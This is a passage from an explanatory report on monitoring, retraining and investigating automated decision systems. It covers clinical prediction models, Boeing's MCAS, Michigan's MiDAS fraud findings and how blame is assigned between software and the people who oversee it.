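Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibrating for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones, such as the growth of telehealth. Recalibrating would not have helped the offices that used the Veterans flags, because the same veterans would still have been in the top 10%.

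Retraining a model only when a trigger is met avoids needless changes, but someone has to choose the trigger. One specialist interviewed by Owens and colleagues retrains models when their predictions drift past set thresholds, after allowing for regular patterns such as the difference between Mondays and Fridays. After a sudden change, a hospital may also have to wait for enough data to retrain. With 1,000 hospitalisations a month and a sepsis rate of 3.3%, it gets data on only 33 septic patients a month.

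Retraining on a schedule doesn't depend on detecting a problem, but it gives the hospital a new, untested model each time. Another interviewee wanted something like a car's service manual, with a check for drift every three months. Checking on a fixed schedule, and retraining only when a check finds a reason to, would avoid most unnecessary replacements. Either way, the hospital should run the new version silently alongside the old one before switching, and keep the old one in case it needs to switch back.

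Operators can withdraw a system temporarily. Amusa and colleagues report that in one study, sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the pandemic and the hospital deactivated the model for a time. Deactivating a model is reasonable when staff can't tell good alerts from bad, but only if they can still screen patients themselves.

### Approving changes in advance

Balcarcel and colleagues note that medical device regulation traditionally assumes a fixed product. A manufacturer that retrains its model may therefore need permission again. In the United States, a 2022 law lets the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow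 a manufacturer to retrain a sepsis model every year, provided that the model's sensitivity on a fixed set of tests stays above a stated minimum.

The plan's value depends on those tests. In the septic shock example, the first retrained model matches the latest records perfectly, so it would pass a test of accuracy alone, even though using it raises the rate of shock from 20% to 30%. Plans also apply only to software that the FDA regulates as a device, which excludes many tools hospitals use. Permission to update a model also doesn't ensure that anyone will notice when it needs updating.

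### Who is responsible

Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 clinicians, informatics specialists, computer scientists and legal experts. Nearly all discussed drift or problems with data and models, but the researchers found no well-established, structured monitoring, even at large academic hospitals. One chief medical informatics officer said his institution had monitored nothing five years earlier and had begun by checking models once a year.

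When the researchers asked who should do the monitoring, people often named someone other than themselves. A machine-learning researcher doubted that monitoring was a researcher's job, and thought hospital IT teams were too busy with old software to do it. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to catch errors with taking every player except the goalkeeper off a soccer field.

Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum and argue that it partly suits institutions, which may escape liability for harms they never looked for. That is their interpretation of a small set of interviews, mostly with Americans engaged in academic research, and the interviews can't show how common the motive is. Amusa and colleagues give some evidence that monitoring is lacking. They found that few published accounts of prediction models in use described any.

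One interviewee proposed copying American rules for medical laboratories. Each certified laboratory must appoint a director, who can delegate the work but has to document its testing and oversight. A hospital could likewise make one person responsible for its prediction models. Kopanitsa argues for sharing responsibility among clinical, IT and quality staff, because model developers can't fix a hospital's missing data or late records.

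The two proposals are compatible if the named person makes sure each alarm reaches someone who can act on it. A written plan might have an informatics nurse check the charts every Monday and give the IT department two days to restore a missing input. It should also let the senior doctor on duty switch off a faulty alert without waiting for a committee.

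## Working out which failure caused the harm

A control chart can show a hospital that errors have increased, but not why. Suppose a man on a ward dies of sepsis after the system gave him a low score and the nurse didn't call a doctor. The system's label may have left out patients like him. The ward may differ from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Or the nurse may have trusted the score over what she could see at the bedside. These failures need different repairs, so the hospital has to know which one occurred. An investigator can often find out by reconstructing the case and rerunning it with one thing changed at a time.

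### Reconstructing and replaying a case

The investigator begins with two timelines. One lists every reading the system received, when it arrived, which software version was running and what score it produced. The other lists what the nurse could see, including other alerts and the patient himself, and how many other patients she had. The timelines may differ. If a lactate result reached the nurse's screen at 2:10 but didn't reach the system until 3:40, nobody at the time would have seen a score calculated from the complete record.

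Next, the investigator runs the recorded inputs through the same version of the software. If the score differs from the recorded one, the records are incomplete or the software has changed. If the scores match, the investigator checks whether the system met its specification. For a written rule, the investigator can work out the result by hand. For a learned model, the investigator asks how the label would have classified the patient. If the patient would have counted as a non-case because nobody ordered blood cultures, the low score was correct under the specification, and the hospital has a specification error.

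If the score was wrong even by the system's own specification, the investigator replaces unusual inputs with values typical of the training data. Suppose this ward measures breathing rate every eight hours, but the training hospitals measured it every hour. If adding plausible hourly readings turns the low score into a high one, the gaps in the data may explain the miss. But one replay shows only that this patient's score depended on those readings. To establish distribution shift, the hospital must also show that the system misses patients with such gaps more often than it missed patients in its original tests.

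The last test concerns the overseer. Nurses who haven't heard about the case review it among ordinary ones, with the same display and time limit. Only half of them see the system's score.

| With the score | Without the score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most miss the sepsis | Most catch it | Automation bias |
| Most miss it | Most miss it | Too little evidence, time or training |
| Most catch it | Most catch it | Something particular to that nurse or shift |

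One fresh reviewer's judgment is weak evidence. Even if 8 of 10 nurses catch the sepsis without the score and 3 of 10 catch it with the score, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. With 20 nurses in each group and the same proportions, the chance is below 1%.

### When the tests cannot separate the failures

Sometimes a failure fits two categories because nobody recorded which patients a rule was for. When the adult sepsis rule fails on a children's ward, for example, an investigator could blame distribution shift or could equally call the missing age limit a specification error. The hospital doesn't need to choose between them, because the repair is the same.

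Language models are harder to replay because the same input can produce different outputs. If an agent skipped an allergy check and does so again in three of 20 reruns, the investigator can't tell whether something unusual in the case caused the mistake or whether the agent makes it just as often in ordinary cases. To find out, the investigator would also have to run the agent many times on ordinary cases.

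It is also hard to establish what a person noticed. The nurse may have seen that the patient was confused and dismissed it because of the score, or she may never have looked. Asking her later may not help, since some pilots in the simulator study described earlier remembered supporting evidence that was never there.

The harm may have required several failures, in which case fixing any one of them would have prevented it. The official investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX describe such a case.

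### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down when the angle became too steep by tilting the stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch, according to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

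The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor with one that read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. The next morning, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down soon after take-off from Jakarta. The crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control, and all 189 people on board died.

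The timelines show how little the pilots knew. Their manuals didn't mention MCAS, which was receiving a false reading from one angle sensor. The pilots got a stall warning that shook the control column and messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. They didn't get the message that the two angle sensors disagreed, because a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional display.

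Comparing what MCAS did on the flight with its specification points to a specification error. MCAS responded to a high reading as its designers had specified, and that response brought down an aircraft that was not about to stall. The other sensor was working and gave normal readings, and MCAS would not have activated if it had used that sensor or required the two to agree. The faulty reading was the trigger, but the design let one faulty reading move the stabiliser.

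Boeing accepted a single sensor because its engineers assumed pilots would respond to an unintended activation within three seconds and then remove the force on the controls with the electric trim switches. They therefore rated such an activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This rating meant they didn't have to carry out the detailed analyses that could have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

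Whether the Lion Air captain met the three-second assumption depends on which response counts. He pulled back on the control column in under two seconds, but used the trim switches only after MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for 10 seconds. MCAS could move the stabiliser 0.81° in three seconds and reach its limit of 2.5° in 10. Boeing had raised that limit from 0.6° during development, so two uncorrected activations were enough to put the stabiliser in its extreme nose-down position.

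Tests could have revealed the problem. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) says that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser but left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. KNKT adds that the tests covered only the original 0.6° limit, although the NTSB describes a simulator evaluation after the limit changed, which left the rating the same. Boeing's test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would correct each one.

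The sensor itself was not especially unreliable. Boeing recorded 25 stall-warning activations, mostly caused by these sensors, in 240 million flight hours across all 737s. That is about one per 10 million hours, close to the limit KNKT gives for a hazardous failure. For the MAX, KNKT estimates one failure per million hours of sensor use, ten times that limit, but the estimate rests on a single failure, so the true rate could be far lower or higher. The severity of a failure mattered more than its frequency, and Boeing's severity rating depended on how pilots would behave.

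### Three crews and the same software

Two other flights come close to the fresh-reviewer test. On one of them, the evening before the crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They also had a third pilot in the cockpit, who warned that the aircraft was diving. After MCAS had activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain stopped it by switching off the electric trim, and they landed safely.

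After the Lion Air crash, American regulators told 737 MAX pilots to use the same switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 apparently did so when a false sensor reading activated MCAS, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. Based on flight data, the switches were apparently on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died. This account comes from preliminary data. The NTSB used those data to compare the three flights and found that the crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

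These results don't fit automation bias. The Lion Air pilots resisted MCAS from the beginning but struggled to work out what was moving the stabiliser. They would not have learned that MCAS existed by being more sceptical of automation, but they might have from a clearer warning and training on the fault.

The comparison isn't a controlled test, because the crew that landed safely had discussed the new sensor with an engineer and had an extra person watching. James Albright, a pilot, warns in *Case Study Lion Air 610* (2019) that blaming the design may obscure the need for better pilot training. The Lion Air first officer's performance supports his concern. He could not recall the emergency steps he was supposed to know by heart, and his training records already showed trouble with checklists and aircraft handling. But the design was supposed to be safe with pilots of ordinary skill.

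Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. They defined a contributing factor as one whose removal would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Such a list is more useful for preventing another crash than choosing a single cause.

### MiDAS and Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). MiDAS decided who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the system was designed to operate without human oversight, and that it wrongly flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*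 (2016) describes innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

A later review found that 93% of the fraud findings the computer made were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017), so their positive predictive value was 7%. This doesn't mean that MiDAS was wrong about 93% of all claims, since most claims may never have led to a fraud finding.

The agency published a lower figure. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that reviewers had overturned 6,872 of 14,454 fraud findings, or 47.5%. The two rates can't describe the same set of cases. The agency's rate may be lower because its set included cases that staff had helped to decide. If so, nearly half of the findings were wrong despite human involvement.

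Averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals. The agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter of the year, much as Robodebt did with annual income, so someone who lost a job partway through the quarter could seem to have concealed earnings.

The replay tests clearly show a specification error, because software that averages wages correctly still reaches the wrong conclusion about people who have just lost a job. It isn't distribution shift, because these are the people unemployment insurance exists to serve. Automation bias can't explain decisions that no person reviewed. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and trained staff took over.

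A fresh review in 2014 might not have helped, however, because a reviewer who accepted the averaging as the agency's rule would have confirmed the findings. The federal Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging. Fresh reviewers must therefore judge cases against the purpose of the rule, using evidence such as weekly pay records.

The reversal rates are also an imperfect measure of innocence. The agency reversed a finding based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do, so some people whose findings were reversed may have been overpaid. Still, an agency that can't show which weeks someone worked has no basis for accusing them of fraud.

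### How the failures make each other worse

The three failures can also cause one another. Suppose a hospital's system gives wrong output for 5% of patients and nurses catch 60% of the errors, so 2% of patients have an uncaught error. Two years later, the patient population has changed, the system is wrong for 15% of patients, and nurses catch only 40% of the errors, so 9% of patients have an uncaught error.

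| | Wrong output | Share caught | Uncaught errors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| Only the system gets worse | 15% | 60% | 60 |
| Only the check gets worse | 5% | 40% | 30 |
| Both get worse | 15% | 40% | 90 |

The worse system alone would add 40 uncaught errors per 1,000 patients, and the worse check alone would add 10. Together they add 70, because the worse check also misses more of the errors that the worse system adds.

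This also means nobody can divide the harm neatly between the two failures. Repairing the system would prevent 60 of the 90 errors and restoring the check would prevent 30, but doing both would prevent only 70. The percentage of harm attributed to distribution shift therefore depends on which comparison the investigator chose.

Nurses may catch a smaller share of the system's errors even if they work as carefully as before. Suppose 50 of the 150 errors are of a familiar kind, and nurses still catch 60% of those, or 30. The other 100 involve a kind of patient they haven't seen the system misjudge before, and they catch 30% of those, also 30. In total, they catch 60 of 150, or 40%. A manager who saw only the overall drop might blame complacency, when the nurses needed to learn about a new kind of error.

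Monitoring can hide the decline if the hospital treats the nurses' final decisions as correct, because it then counts an error only when a nurse corrects one. At launch, the hospital would record 30 errors per 1,000 patients instead of the actual 50. If the system later produced 150 errors per 1,000 patients and nurses caught only 20% of them, the hospital would again record 30, although uncaught errors had risen from 20 to 120.

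Retraining on those decisions can make the errors permanent. Among the 100 patients of the unfamiliar kind, nurses corrected 30 answers and accepted 70 wrong ones. A model that learns the most common recorded answer for such patients will learn the wrong one, though it would have learned the right one if the nurses had caught 60% of these errors. The hospital can avoid this by taking its labels from an independent review of patients' later records instead of from accepted output.

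A wrong specification can make monitoring results misleading even without these effects. If Michigan's agency had tested only whether MiDAS averaged wages correctly, the system could have scored perfectly. Boeing's safety assessment had a similar weakness. It treated the pilots as a dependable check, and any error rate looks acceptable if overseers are assumed to catch every error.

### Who should take the blame

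After an accident, people often look for the last person who could have prevented it. That person may be what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to stop. Blaming the Lion Air first officer for trimming too little would leave the next crew with the same single sensor and missing warning.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses a British case in which people took the blame for errors in a system they did not control. The Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those who trusted the accounts found it easier to believe that hundreds of thefts had occurred than that the software was faulty.

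People can also blame the software for officials' decisions. Michigan officials decided to use unemployment software to accuse people of fraud without human review. Yet in a letter, Dale (2023), the director of the state's unemployment agency, attributed many of the agency's problems to a "technology system implemented under Gov. Rick Snyder", a former governor.

Operators sometimes neglect plain duties. The airline's manual required the captain who landed the Lion Air aircraft safely to report the stall warning. He did not, and he also did not report that he had switched off the electric trim. The engineer who fitted the sensor did not record the results of its installation test, and the photographs he later gave investigators as proof showed a different aircraft. Neither man needed to know about MCAS to do these things.

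The captain's omission of the stall warning was understandable, since he thought it resulted from the faults he did report. KNKT also found that the airline gave its staff too little training in recognising hazards. This may reduce his share of the blame, but his report was still incomplete.

Both the driver and the design were at fault in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, which Kahn and colleagues describe. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Federal regulators who later examined many Autopilot crashes concluded that its design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In the weeks before the 2016 crash, Tesla's own president had tested the system and admitted that he missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Since someone who knew the product that well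 stopped paying attention, its designers had reason to expect that customers would too.

The fresh-reviewer test can make such judgements fairer. If 9 of 10 nurses catch the error under the same conditions, the hospital has reason to ask why the original nurse missed it. If only 3 of 10 do, an average colleague in her place would have had a 70% chance of missing it too. The hospital can still correct a lapse on her part, but it shouldn't expect that to prevent the same error with later patients.

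### What the records must contain

None of these tests will work without records that someone planned in advance.

| Step | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct what the system received | Inputs with arrival times, missing values, software version, settings and output |
| Reconstruct what the overseer saw | Screen contents, other alerts, workload, time spent, decision and reason |
| Replay against the specification | A working copy of that version, with the purpose, scope and assumptions behind it |
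| Replay with typical inputs | A description of the training data, and test results for each kind of case |
| Give the case to fresh reviewers | The right answer, established independently, and ordinary cases to mix in |

For an AI agent, the record should also include its instructions, the output it received from each tool and any approvals it requested. Hospitals and companies must keep these records long enough for investigators to use them. The British X-ray monitoring platform described earlier deleted its raw data after 30 days, so an investigator who learned of a missed cancer months later could not have replayed the case.

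Design assumptions are easy to leave unwritten because they seem obvious to the people who make them. In *AI Fails*, Rotner, Hodge and Danley (2020) recommend that developers write down their assumptions, the uses they did and did not intend, and the trade-offs they accepted. Boeing might have written, "pilots will correct each activation within three seconds, even with other alarms sounding". A reviewer could then have asked for a test with the alarms on. Boeing did not update its main safety document after raising the limit to 2.5°, so the regulator's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

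Lion Air's flight recorders let investigators reconstruct both flights second by second, but the maintenance records were incomplete. *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (South China Morning Post, 2019) reports that 31 pages were missing from the October logs.

Near-miss records matter as much as accident records because they can arrive in time to prevent an accident. The captain who landed safely filed an electronic report that night, but the airline's safety department did not process it until office hours the next morning, after the aircraft had crashed. The manager on duty saw his account of unreliable airspeed and a trim system running the wrong way, but treated the problem as a routine fault. If the report form had included a question about whether the crew had switched off any automatic system, and every "yes" had gone to someone with the authority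 to ground the aircraft, it might not have taken off again.
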